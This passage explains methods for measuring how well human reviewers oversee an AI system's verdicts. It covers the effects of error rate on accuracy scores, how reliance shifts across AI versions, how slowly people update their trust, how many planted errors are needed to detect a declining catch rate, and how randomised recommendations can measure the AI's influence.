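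Overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong, so a score from a test with extra errors doesn't show how accurate an overseer will be in practice. With the same habits, the software reviewer would score 66% in a test where half the verdicts were wrong, but 94% if only 1% were. A company that oversamples errors should therefore report her results for right and wrong verdicts separately, and combine them only after weighting them by the error rate it expects in practice.

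### When the AI changes after the test

A reviewer's scores describe how she works with one version of an AI on one mix of cases. Suppose she keeps the same habits as in the 200-change record, correcting 80% of her own errors after right advice and keeping half of her right answers against wrong advice. If her errors remain independent of the AI's, the value of those habits depends on how accurate the AI is:

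| AI alone | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 72% |
| 80% | 75% | 83.5% |
| 95% | 75% | 92% |

With the middle system, she is more accurate than either she or the AI would be alone. With the weakest, she would be more accurate if she ignored it, and with the strongest, her decisions are about three points less accurate than the AI's own. Her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are the same with all three systems, so an audit that measured only these would not detect the differences.

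People adjust their beliefs when a system's accuracy differs from what they expected, but slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks but stayed fixed within each one. As people saw results, their beliefs about its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. They also carried beliefs over from one task to the next. A person who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though accuracy at checking grammar is weak evidence of accuracy at planning travel.

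If reviewers behave the same way, they will keep treating an updated AI much like the old one, and trust it on unfamiliar kinds of code because it did well on familiar ones. The company therefore needs to repeat its measurements after every significant update. Planting errors continuously works better for this than testing once a year, but each update makes the earlier results less relevant. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 65% takes about 330 planted errors before the update and another 330 after it, so a company that updates its AI every few months may never collect enough to notice a moderate decline.

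### When nobody knows the right answer

Most of these measures assume that every question has a right answer that somebody can look up. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, and cites earlier work in which inconsistent AI advice still influenced people's moral judgements.

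A company can still measure how much the AI influences people on such questions by choosing at random which option it will favour, as the Anthropic trial did. Suppose there are two sound ways to repair the upload page. The programmers can clean the file names that users type, or ignore them and store each file under a random name. For each repair, a coin flip decides which method the AI will recommend, and the reviewer then chooses one. Her susceptibility is

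influence = P(chooses cleaning | AI favours cleaning) − P(chooses cleaning | AI favours random names)

If an overseer chooses cleaning 80% of the time when the AI recommends it and 30% of the time when it doesn't, the AI's influence is 50 percentage points. Over many repairs, only the AI's recommendation can explain a difference that large, so in at least half of the cases the opposite recommendation would have changed her choice.

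The method doesn't require a first judgement, so it is useful when the AI usually states its preference before the person has formed one. It can also isolate the effect of explanations. The company could show the recommendation alone for a random half of the repairs and include the AI's reasons for the other half. If the influence is 35 points without the reasons and 50 points with them, the reasons account for 15 points.

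Randomising which answer the AI favours on questions without known answers can show how much it influences a reviewer, but not whether that influence is excessive. An influence of 50 points could come from a reviewer who weighs good arguments carefully or from one who accepts whatever she reads last. To tell them apart, the company would also have to randomise which answer the AI favours on questions with known answers, and see whether she follows it more often when it favours the right one. The company would then have to assume that she treats the questions without known answers in the same way.
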